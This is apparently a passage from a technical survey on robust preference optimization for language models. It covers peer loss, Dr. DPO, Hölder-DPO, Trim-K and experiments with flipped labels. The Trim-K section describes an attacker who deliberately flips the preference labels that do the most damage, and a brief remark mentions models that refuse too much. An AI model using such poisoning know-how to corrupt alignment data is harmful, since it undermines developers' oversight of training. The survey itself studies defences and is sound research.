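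A single pair has no finite optimum when its observed win probability exceeds 1 − ε′. Observed win probabilities never exceed 1 − ε, so underestimating the flip rate never causes this failure. Liu and Tao's bound also prevents it, because a rate at or below the lowest observed label probability keeps every pair's fitted probability at or below 1. When the evidence is weak, choosing ε′ too low is safer than choosing it too high.

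### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* gives a training method that doesn't require estimating the flip rates. For each example, it subtracts the loss on a mismatched example, which pairs the input of one random example with the label of another, from the ordinary loss. A model that always predicts the more common label gets no advantage, because its predictions match the mismatched labels equally often. The paper proves that the average peer loss on noisy labels is 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ times its average on clean labels, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two classes' flip rates. Both averages therefore have the same minimizer.

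That minimizer is also the most accurate classifier if the two clean classes are equally common. Otherwise, the mismatched term needs a weight whose ideal value depends on the flip rates, and the paper tunes that weight on noisy validation labels. Randomizing the order within each preference pair balances the classes, because each slot then wins half the time.

The experiments used a small neural network on ten tabular datasets. With balanced classes and 40% of the labels in each class flipped, peer loss reached 81.9% accuracy on Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences. The corrected loss with the true flip rates reached 75.4%, and the ordinary loss reached 62.6%. On the Image dataset, with flip rates of 20% and 40%, the corrected loss did better, reaching 86.2% against 83.6% for peer loss.

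For preference data, peer loss turns out to be a loss from the previous section. A mismatched label favors either slot with equal probability, so the subtracted term averages ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]. What remains is

ℓ(z) − ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] = ½[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)],

and for the logistic loss this is −z/2. Apart from scale and a constant, that is the unhinged loss, with the same lack of a lower limit and the same tendency to rank responses by wins minus losses. Starting from the sigmoid loss gives the sigmoid loss back, minus a constant. Peer loss therefore avoids the flip rate in the same way as symmetric losses do, and it gives up the sizes of the reward gaps as well.

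Datasets that store a "chosen" and a "rejected" response need their slots shuffled before training with peer loss. If the chosen response always occupies slot one, every label is the same, so the mismatched examples have the same distribution as the real ones. The average peer loss is then zero for every model, and the model learns nothing.

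## DPO variants for outliers, worst-case reweighting and adversarial flips

The corrected loss needs a flip rate, and the theorems for it and for symmetric losses assume that flips are random. The proofs for three DPO variants assume neither a known flip rate nor random flips. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs whose label is unlikely under the model. Hölder-DPO uses a loss under which a label that strongly disagrees with the model has almost no effect. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the pairs where a deliberate flip would do the most damage.

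### Dr. DPO's weights

Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, let the weights vary within a limited distance of the original dataset. If the weights w average 1, the distance is KL = average of w·log w. For a given model, Dr. DPO picks the weights that maximize

average of w·log σ(z) − β′ · KL.

This is the RLHF objective again, with pairs in place of responses, log σ(z) in place of the reward and β′ in place of β. The solution has the same form, so each pair's weight is σ(z)^(1/β′) divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. Substituting these weights and changing the sign gives the training loss:

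−β′ log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′)).

With a very large β′, all weights are close to 1 and the loss is nearly the same as ordinary DPO. A small β′ almost completely removes pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pairs whose log-likelihoods log σ(z) are −0.1 and −1.0, where the second pair's label is flipped. The weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and nearly 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1.

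The weights maximize the likelihood, so they are the most favorable to the model, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing against the worst case. Worst-case weights would be 0.58 and 1.42, which emphasizes the flipped label. Worst-case optimization suits cases where the labels are right but the users' preferences differ from the annotators'. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) optimizes over a set of preference models for that purpose.

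At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is −log(average of σ(z)). Since σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), this equals −log(1 − average sigmoid loss), which increases with the average sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO therefore has the same minimizers as SymPO with the sigmoid loss. These minimizers are unaffected by symmetric flips but do not preserve the sizes of the reward gaps. This equivalence is exact only if the average covers the whole dataset. The published code averages over each batch, and with one pair per batch the loss reduces to ordinary DPO.

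For β′ above 1, the best gap on a pair with a free score is finite. If q is the observed win probability, it is

(β′/(β′ − 1)) · log(q/(1 − q)).

Dr. DPO stretches the gaps that flips compress. Flips multiply small gaps by 1 − 2ε, so the two effects cancel for close pairs when β′ = 1/(2ε), which is 2.5 at ε = 0.2 and 1.25 at ε = 0.4. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the best β′ falls as more labels are flipped. On clean labels, any finite β′ exaggerates the gaps. For a single pair, lowering DPO's β could stretch the gap in the same way, so Dr. DPO has a distinct effect only where pairs share parameters.

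### What the distributional bound says about flips

Wu and colleagues' theorem is meant to show that Dr. DPO protects against flipped labels. It bounds the loss on O′, an ideal reweighting of the data that favors the correctly labeled pairs and stays within the allowed distance of the dataset. With high probability, this loss is at most the Dr. DPO loss on N samples plus an error term that shrinks like 1/√N.

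The inequality is reversed because the proof drops a minus sign. The proof shows that the average of log σ(z) on O′ is at most its maximum over all allowed reweightings. Since log σ(z) is the negative of the loss, this gives a lower bound on the loss. In the example with two pairs, the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45, while the unweighted loss on the same pairs is 0.55. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on clean labels.

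Even a corrected bound would give little assurance about flips in particular, because KL distance does not distinguish flipped pairs from others. Removing the flipped 20% of a dataset gives a reweighting at a KL distance of −log(0.8) ≈ 0.22, the same as removing any other 20%. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of whichever pairs the current model contradicts, and these are mostly flips only if the model is already mostly right. For random flips, the match with the sigmoid loss is a better guarantee than the theorem.

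### Hölder-DPO and vanishing influence

Maximum likelihood is sensitive to flips because −log σ(z) grows without limit as σ(z) approaches zero. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the fact that minimizing DPO's loss also minimizes the KL divergence between the data and the model. They replace it with a Hölder divergence, from a family that includes KL, and settle on a member called the density power divergence. Writing u = σ(z) for the model's probability of the recorded label, the loss on one pair is

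−(1 + γ)u^γ + γu^(1+γ),

where γ is a setting, 2 by default, unrelated to the γ in earlier bounds. The loss stays between −1 and 0, so no single label can dominate the total. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient weight of γ(1 + γ)u^γ(1 − u)².

The table gives gradient weights relative to their value at a margin of zero. The Dr. DPO weights omit the average in the denominator, which is the same for every pair in a batch.

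| Observed margin z | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

At a margin of −4, a pair has almost no effect on Hölder-DPO training, whether its label is flipped or the label is correct and the model is wrong. With equal step sizes, raising a correctly labeled pair's margin from −4 to 0 takes about 58 times as long with Hölder-DPO as with the logistic loss, and 13 times as long with the sigmoid loss.

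Fujisawa and colleagues' guarantee concerns the influence function, the rate at which the trained parameters change as a small share of flipped labels enters a clean dataset. A loss is redescending if this influence returns to zero as the model's disagreement with the flipped label grows without limit. They prove that Hölder-DPO is redescending when the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. They also state that DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO are not. This is doubtful for Dr. DPO, because the gradient weight that Wu and colleagues derive tends to zero, as the table shows. The weights for the sigmoid, ramp and forward-corrected losses also tend to zero.

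Redescending influence describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of flips as their contradiction with the model grows without bound, so it does not cover many flips on close pairs. It also does not ensure that a model recovers the clean probabilities. At γ = 1, the loss (1 − u)² − 1 is redescending, but on a pair whose score can vary freely, its minimizer is the observed win probability q, the same as for the logistic loss. The influence is the gradient weight divided by the curvature of the loss, and for such a pair the curvature vanishes along with the gradient weight.

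At its default γ = 2, Hölder-DPO has the loss −(3u² − 2u³). The loss values at margins z and −z always sum to −1, so the loss is symmetric, and symmetric flips leave its minimizer unchanged. For random flips, this is a stronger result than the redescending property. However, the loss also discards the sizes of the reward gaps.

This symmetry depends on an approximation. The original divergence integrates the term in u^(1+γ) over all possible pairs, and Fujisawa and colleagues replace that integral with the average over the dataset. They call the approximation coarse and leave a more precise one to future work. A better approximation might change the properties that make the current loss robust.

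### Estimating the share of bad labels

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. If flipped labels have no influence, the rest of the data look like the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε. They therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a free factor ξ, find its best value and take 1 − ξ as the estimate. Their formula simplifies to

1 − (average of u) × (average of u^γ) / (average of u^(1+γ)).

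They print the final estimate as the minimum of this and zero, which would always be zero, so they presumably mean the maximum. If a model gives probability 1 to every correct label and 0 to every flipped one, the formula returns ε exactly. The method then flags the estimated share of pairs, starting with the lowest u.

The estimate assumes that u^γ is near zero for flipped labels under the clean model. On a pair with clean win probability p, the average of u² over flipped labels is p(1 − p). That is 0.01 at p = 0.99 but 0.16 at p = 0.8, where clean labels average 0.52. The estimate therefore counts sincere disagreement as bad labels. Suppose every pair has p = 0.8 and no labels are flipped. The estimate is then 0.14 if the model's probabilities are exactly right, and 0.2, the share of minority choices, if training with γ = 2 has pushed the margins to their limit. Fujisawa and colleagues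 accept this for tasks such as removing toxicity, where they treat the majority view as the truth, but consider it inappropriate for deliberation and opinion formation.

In their film-review experiment, the estimates were accurate up to 20% flips and then leveled off. With 40% flips, the estimate depended on γ:

| γ | Estimated share of bad labels | Share of flagged pairs that were flipped |
|---|---|---|
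| 1 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 79% |

A developer who does not know the true rate cannot tell which row to trust. The estimates were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace poor responses. Its pairs are probably more lopsided, as the assumption requires.

On the original HH-RLHF, with the small model Phi-2, the estimate was about 0.25, which is not a flip rate because it includes sincere disagreement. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed pairs and found many requests that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information. Reversing the labels would not fix these pairs. Removing the pairs may still help, and every method they tested improved on the filtered data.

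### Trim-K against deliberate flips

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, up to K of N, and a developer who knows K but not which labels changed. Their defense relies on the result that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the pair's gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters. The length of this shift, β‖v‖, is the pair's impact score. A flip reverses v without changing its length, so the developer can compute the scores from attacked data before training.

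Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It does not try to find the flipped pairs. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r by score a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise. It approaches Trim-K as τ goes to zero and ordinary DPO as τ grows. The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, which gives the highest-scoring pair a weight of 0.09, the pair ranked 24,000 a weight of 0.30, and the pair ranked 48,000 a weight of almost 1.

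The proof compares the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. The difference splits into two parts:

- The clean bias is the error from discarding pairs, which would exist even without an attack. It is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores and δ is the highest remaining score.
- The surviving damage comes from flips among the remaining pairs, and is at most Kδ/(N − K).

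This holds for every choice of up to K flips. Without trimming, flips change the gradient by at most S/N, which is always less than the sum of the two limits above. Trimming therefore has a better guarantee only if the actual clean bias is well below its limit. Suppose N = 10,000, K = 1,000, the removed scores average 1.5 and the highest remaining score is 1. Flips can then shift ordinary DPO's gradient by up to 0.15. After trimming, the surviving damage is at most 0.11 and the clean bias at most 0.25, so trimming has the smaller guaranteed error only if the actual clean bias is below 0.04. Trimming works best when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest and the remaining pairs have roughly the same average gradient as the full dataset.

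Yang and colleagues then bound the effect on the trained model. If both runs use full-batch gradient descent from the same starting parameters with a small enough step size, their parameters differ by at most Δ/μ, however long training lasts. Here Δ is the clean bias plus the limit on surviving damage, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss on the remaining pairs. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the squared distance between their parameters. Soft-Trim-K has a bound of the same form.

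The bound relies on two demanding assumptions, that the policy is log-linear and that training stays within a fixed distance R of the reference parameters. It can also be very loose because μ is small. With feature vectors of length at most 1, β = 1 and 384 trainable dimensions, as in the paper's experiments, μ is at most 1/384. A gradient error of 0.1 then gives a KL bound of at least 737, while the measured divergences were below 0.2. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² changes the parameter bound to (Δ + λR)/(μ + λ), which is an average of Δ/μ and R weighted by μ and λ. The penalty therefore tightens the bound only when Δ/μ exceeds R. Even then the bound stays above R, and the assumption about the training region already limits the distance between the two runs to 2R.

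Yang and colleagues tested the defense on 160,000 pairs from the SHP dataset with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, over sets of 100 candidate responses. When the flips targeted the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. Trim-K removes those same pairs, so 0.018 mostly reflects the loss of 30% of the clean data. When the attacker instead aimed for a particular policy, trimming helped much less. With the same penalty on the parameters, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming, 0.118 with Trim-K and 0.123 with Soft-Trim-K.

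The developer must also choose K. If it is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, training loses more clean pairs. Each lost pair removes a lot of information about θ, because a long v also makes a label more informative. At attack budgets below 20%, Yang and colleagues found that trimming and regularization could do more harm than the attack. Trim-K also does not correct random flips, because removing pairs by score leaves the same expected flip rate among the remaining pairs.

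### How the three methods compare

| Method | What the developer must supply or assume | What the proof covers | Cost on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | β′, and a model that is already mostly right | Risk on reweighted data, but only from below | Exaggerated reward gaps, with no finite optimum for a single pair at β′ ≤ 1 |
| Hölder-DPO | γ, and nearly certain clean preferences for the estimate of bad labels | Parameters, for a tiny share of strongly contradicted flips | No finite optimum for a single pair at γ = 2, and slow correction of the model's errors |
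| Trim-K | An upper limit K on the flips, and a log-linear policy | Parameters and KL divergence from the clean-label policy, for any K flips | Loss of the K pairs with the highest impact scores |
| Soft-Trim-K | K and τ, and a log-linear policy | The same, with a different constant | Less weight on those pairs |

rDPO's theorem bounds the policy's reward directly when flips are random and their rate is known, but none of the proofs above does. Trim-K comes closest, because Pinsker's inequality converts its KL bound into a reward bound when rewards are bounded. Luo and colleagues add that the theory behind Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO does not establish which comparisons are flipped. Their method, RW-DPO, estimates a reliability weight for each pair, while FA-DPO models each pair's flip probability. A later section covers both methods.

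## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

The proofs so far give few guarantees for large neural policies, so experiments are needed to show whether the robust losses help in practice. Researchers usually reverse a random share of the labels in a preference dataset, train models on it with several methods, and score the models on held-out prompts. The injected flips satisfy the assumption of symmetric noise by construction, and the experimenter knows their rate. These tests can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence of how it handles real annotators' errors, which remain in the dataset along with the injected ones.

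### Film reviews with 40% flips

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the first test of rDPO. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of IMDb film reviews and had it write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier played the part of the hidden reward, and in each pair the more positive continuation won. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The same classifier then scored new reviews by the trained models:

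| Method | Mean reward, step 200 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels. At step 1,000 the standard deviation across reviews was 0.32 for DPO, and for a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.88 the largest possible value is about 0.325. Nearly every review therefore scored close to 0 or close to 1, and DPO's model wrote a negative review about 12% of the time. The standard deviations do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

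The experimental design favors the corrected loss. The continuation with the higher score always won, so every clean label was certain, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores as rewards, a gap of 0.1 would mean a 52% win probability. The filter also removed the closest pairs, where real annotators probably err most. The measure favors aggressive optimization, because a model that writes only glowing reviews gets the top score however far it has moved from the reference policy. At ε = 0.4, flips keep DPO from widening a pair's margin beyond about 0.41, while the corrected loss has no such limit when the clean label is certain.

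The correction also helped in RLHF. With a reward model trained on the flipped labels, the mean reward after one epoch of reinforcement learning was 0.94 for the corrected loss, 0.87 for the conservative loss and 0.78 for the ordinary loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. In DPO, however, the conservative loss did worse than the ordinary one.

Chowdhury and colleagues injected no flips on HH-RLHF. They tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found the best accuracy on a subset of the test set at 0.1, and used that value for conservative DPO too. They measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat, the improvement was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for conservative DPO. For Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4, it was 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2% respectively. The comparison slightly favours rDPO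 because it was the only method they tuned on test data. They also give no error margins.

### Later comparisons of rDPO with DPO

Three later groups tested rDPO as a baseline for their own methods. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. They gave rDPO the exact rate at which they had flipped labels. GPT-4o-mini judged each model's responses to 1,024 prompts against the dataset's reference responses, and the researchers repeated the sampling with 10 random seeds.

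Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the dialogue models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the models' summaries with the ones labeled as preferred in TL;DR.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 26,900 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table gives rDPO's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points. The Mistral and Llama-2 rows are averages over the three datasets.

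| Model and data | No injected flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B, three datasets | −1.9 | −1.5 | not run | +1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, three datasets | −2.0 | +3.9 | not run | +6.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 | not run |

None of these experiments reproduced the clean-label performance of the film-review test. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B reached 55.2% with rDPO and 55.5% with DPO. rDPO's largest gain over DPO was on TL;DR, where Llama-2-7B, also with 40% of labels flipped, reached 46.0% with rDPO and 35.2% with DPO, compared with 56.8% for DPO on the original labels.

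In experiments by Liang and colleagues, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six settings without injected flips and beat it in all six with 40% injected flips. The two losses are identical when ε = 0, so either Liang and colleagues gave rDPO a positive ε on the original labels or the runs differed by chance. An ε above the dataset's own flip rate would hurt rDPO on those labels and matter less as the true rate rises, which fits the results. Their DPO baseline for Mistral-7B on the original UltraFeedback labels is the published score of another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β (90.6%), so that comparison also needs care.

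### Why rDPO's advantage comes and goes

Liang and colleagues suggest that rDPO has little effect because it tolerates noise only if ε equals the true rate, which nobody knows in practice. That does not explain the results of Nishimori and colleagues, who set ε to the injected rate. The true rate was slightly higher because the dataset already contained errors. If 10% of HH-RLHF's labels were already flipped, injecting 20% would bring the total to 26%. Underestimating the rate corrects only part of the distortion, but rDPO should still have gained something over DPO.

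A second possible explanation is that the corrected loss has no lower bound, which lets a flexible model reduce its training loss by memorizing labels. Training for a single pass rules this out, at least when pairs share no responses. The model's parameters do not yet depend on a label when training reaches it, so the corrected gradient is an unbiased estimate of the clean one. Memorization probably matters in longer runs, as it did in the image experiments with 200 epochs, but none of the groups reports testing a clipped version of rDPO on preference data.

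Liang and colleagues also tested early stopping for DPO. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three. On the original labels, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs, so flips shorten the useful length of training. Their main comparison uses the 56.8% figure, which already reflects early stopping for DPO. They don't report rDPO's win rate by epoch.

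Variance is harder to rule out. The factor in Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem implies that 20,000 comparisons with 40% flips carry at most as much information as 800 clean ones. None of the main experiments varied the number of comparisons at a fixed flip rate, so they don't show whether rDPO catches up with more data.

At the start of training, when all margins are zero, rDPO's gradient on every pair is DPO's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 5 at ε = 0.4. This factor scales the useful part of the gradient and the noise equally. Adam and similar optimizers, the usual choice for language models, divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which removes most of the factor. The two methods start to differ noticeably only as margins grow and DPO's gradient shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks as labeled. At ε = 0.4, rDPO's gradient weights stay between 2.0 and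 3.0 for all margins from −4 to 4, so it behaves much like the unhinged loss. The early similarity between rDPO and DPO could explain why one short pass gave nearly equal win rates. But the sigmoid loss also starts with a multiple of DPO's gradient, and it beat DPO in the same experiment, so margins must have grown enough for the choice of loss to matter.

The rDPO baseline may also have been implemented incorrectly. In their appendix, Nishimori and colleagues give rDPO's loss with the second term added instead of subtracted. That formula is conservative DPO's loss multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), and in theory it should do no better than DPO. They also give conservative DPO's loss with its two weights swapped, which at ε = 0 would train the model to prefer the recorded losers. Their conservative DPO matched ordinary DPO at ε = 0, so the runs cannot have used that formula as printed. The rDPO formula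 may also be a misprint, but if the runs used it, their results are not evidence about rDPO.

### Symmetric losses on digits

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses by training reward models on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's reward was its digit, and the Bradley–Terry model generated the clean labels. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher on 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

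| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses had a clear lead at every flip rate. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 3.0 points, which is too small to explain the lead at flip rates of 20% or 40%. Even the symmetric losses lost accuracy as the flip rate rose, probably because a network trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs can memorize many of the labels.

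The ramp and sigmoid losses also came out ahead with no injected flips, but even those labels were noisy by the test's measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a digit beats the one below it only 73% of the time, and about 8.6% of the clean labels favor the smaller digit, averaged over all pairs of different digits. The measure counts these labels as mistakes even though nobody flipped them, and a loss that resists memorizing flipped labels also resists memorizing these.

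The unhinged loss's 77.7% accuracy without flips may come from the network's design, because Nishimori and colleagues clipped its scores to between −20 and 20. As in the earlier example with limited scores, the unhinged loss then pushes every response with more wins than losses to the top of the range and the rest to the bottom, so digits 5 to 9 tie with one another, as do digits 0 to 4. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, 25 have one digit from each group, and the network orders them correctly. Guessing on the other 20 gives an expected accuracy of 35/45, or 77.8%. The near-exact match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the shortfall comes from the limit on the scores.

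### Symmetric losses on language models

The table gives win rates for the Llama-3.2-3B runs. The ROPO row shows results for its loss alone, a mixture of logistic and sigmoid terms, without filtering out suspect pairs.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no injected flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no injected flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
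| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The standard deviations, between 0.8 and 1.9 points, come from the 10 sampling seeds, so the significance tests that Nishimori and colleagues report account for variation in the sampled responses but not variation between training runs. Without flips, the first three methods use the same loss, and their win rates differ by at most 0.2 points, which gives one check on the noise.

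On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points when 40% of labels are flipped and by 3.0 points when none are. On HH-RLHF, the leads are 2.5 and 1.3 points. More than half of the advantage at 40% is therefore present without deliberate flips. The original datasets may contain errors and sincere minority choices, and the sigmoid loss may limit the damage from those too. The loss may also change training in a way unrelated to noise. Nishimori and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every method, so DPO might have closed part of the gap with its own settings.

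By contrast, in Liang and colleagues' ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, replacing DPO's loss with ROPO's lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2% without injected flips and raised it from 82.7% to 86.3% with 40% flips. This would be expected if the loss mainly protects against flips and slightly reduces performance on cleaner data. But the 90.6% is the published Zephyr score, so the comparison without flips also reflects differences between two teams' training.

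The full ROPO method also filters out high-loss pairs and adds new pairs in which the model's own response is the loser. With 40% of labels flipped, filtering brought the win rate to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. Even without injected flips, the full method's win rate on TL;DR was 79%, against 63% for DPO. Liang and colleagues attribute such gains to noise already in the datasets. The added pairs are another possible cause, because they train the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own whether or not any label is wrong. The ablation covers only UltraFeedback, so it doesn't show how much these pairs contribute on TL;DR.

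### Gains that flips do not explain

The safety experiments show even larger gains without injected flips. Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, mixes in the loss for the reversed label on the few pairs in each batch where the model's preference most contradicts the label, and softly caps the largest losses. They used two automatic judges to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. The table gives the rate from one judge, MD-Judge.

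| Method | Pythia win rate, 0% flips | Pythia win rate, 30% flips | Pythia attack success, 0% flips | Pythia attack success, 30% flips | Llama-3-8B win rate, no injected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% | 82.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 82.5% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% | 84.0% |

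On Pythia, the four methods rank in the same order by win rate with and without injected flips, and almost none of the difference between them is due to the flips. DPO's win rate fell least, by 2.4 points against 4.8 for CompassDPO, but without flips it was already close to the untrained model's 40.2%. In a separate ablation on Pythia, limiting the influence of extreme pairs by capping the largest losses helped more than correcting them by mixing in reversed labels.

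rDPO's lead over DPO without injected flips was 12.9 points on Llama-3-8B, 7.6 on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. PKU-SafeRLHF may contain many reversed labels, but that is doubtful, because Yeh and Li found that reversing its suspect labels made training worse. A different explanation is that an ε above the dataset's true flip rate rewards wide margins. In safety training, a wide margin means pushing hard against unsafe responses, and the attack success rate rewards exactly that. On four outside safety benchmarks, rDPO cut Llama-3-8B's average attack success from DPO's 22.9% to 4.0%. Running DPO with a smaller β or a higher learning rate would help to separate the two explanations. Attack success also falls when a model refuses too much, and Liu and colleagues say that CompassDPO does not specifically address over-refusal.

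Luo and colleagues report a similar result for RW-DPO, which estimates how reliable each label is. In their simulations, it had a lower average error in the fitted parameters than DPO, the corrections that use a flip rate, and several recent robust methods. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose. It exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on the unflipped labels and matched the strongest recent method they tested. Undoing the injected flips could be expected only to match DPO on the unflipped labels, so RW-DPO must also have gained from handling the dataset's original errors or from a change in how the model trains.

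### Language models as judges

The win rates in the tables above come from language-model judges, which also make errors. Random errors shrink the differences between methods without changing their order, just as flipped validation labels shrink differences in accuracy. A judge that reversed 20% of its verdicts at random would make a 10-point difference look like 6 points. In the Llama-3.2-3B runs, the measured differences were half a point or less, so random errors of this size could not be hiding a large advantage for rDPO.

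Systematic errors by the judge can change how the trained models rank. Nishimori and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which response was more helpful. But HH-RLHF also contains harmlessness comparisons, where the better response may be a refusal, so the judge may penalize a model for learning from them. Flipping the labels on those pairs could raise the measured score. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and a smaller model from the same developer graded the results, so any bias the two models share, such as a preference for long answers, affects both the labels and the scores.

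## Random clean labels and flips that concentrate on close comparisons

The experiments that injected random flips gave every pair the same chance of being flipped, and most of the theory assumes the same. Real annotation differs from this in two ways. Annotators' sincere choices vary on close pairs, so even an error-free label is partly random. Annotators also probably make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to compare.

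### Two meanings of "clean label"

Suppose response a beats b in 80% of clean comparisons and the flip rate is 0.1. Of 100 annotators, 80 prefer a and 20 prefer b. Flips reverse 8 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, so the dataset has 74 wins for a and 26 for b. If the clean label is what each annotator meant to report, 10 of the 100 records are wrong. If it is the majority preference, 26 are wrong, and 18 of those come from people who reported what they thought.

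The Bradley–Terry model and the corrected loss use the annotator's own choice, which is a random draw. At ε = 0.1, the corrected loss recovers the win probability of 0.8 and a reward gap of 1.39, whose sign gives the majority preference. Symmetric losses recover only the majority preference.

Mixing the two definitions can push the fitted win probability to 1. Suppose a developer treats an expert panel's majority vote as the clean label and finds that 26% of the recorded labels disagree with it. If the developer uses 0.26 as the flip rate, the corrected loss fits a win probability of (0.74 − 0.26)/0.48 = 1, so the reward gap grows without limit, as it does under the sigmoid loss. The majority may be the right target for a math problem with one correct answer, but for a question of tone it ignores the 20% who sincerely disagree.

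The two definitions also describe the same data differently. Menon and colleagues note that if every input has a definite label, and the label flips with probability 1/(1 + exp(|s|)), where s is the input's score, the result is a logistic model. For preferences, s is the reward gap. Bradley–Terry data with no labeling errors therefore have the same distribution as majority labels flipped 40% of the time at a gap of 0.4 and 5% of the time at a gap of 3. The model predicts frequent disagreement on close pairs, so this disagreement is not evidence of extra errors, and the ordinary logistic loss handles it without a correction.

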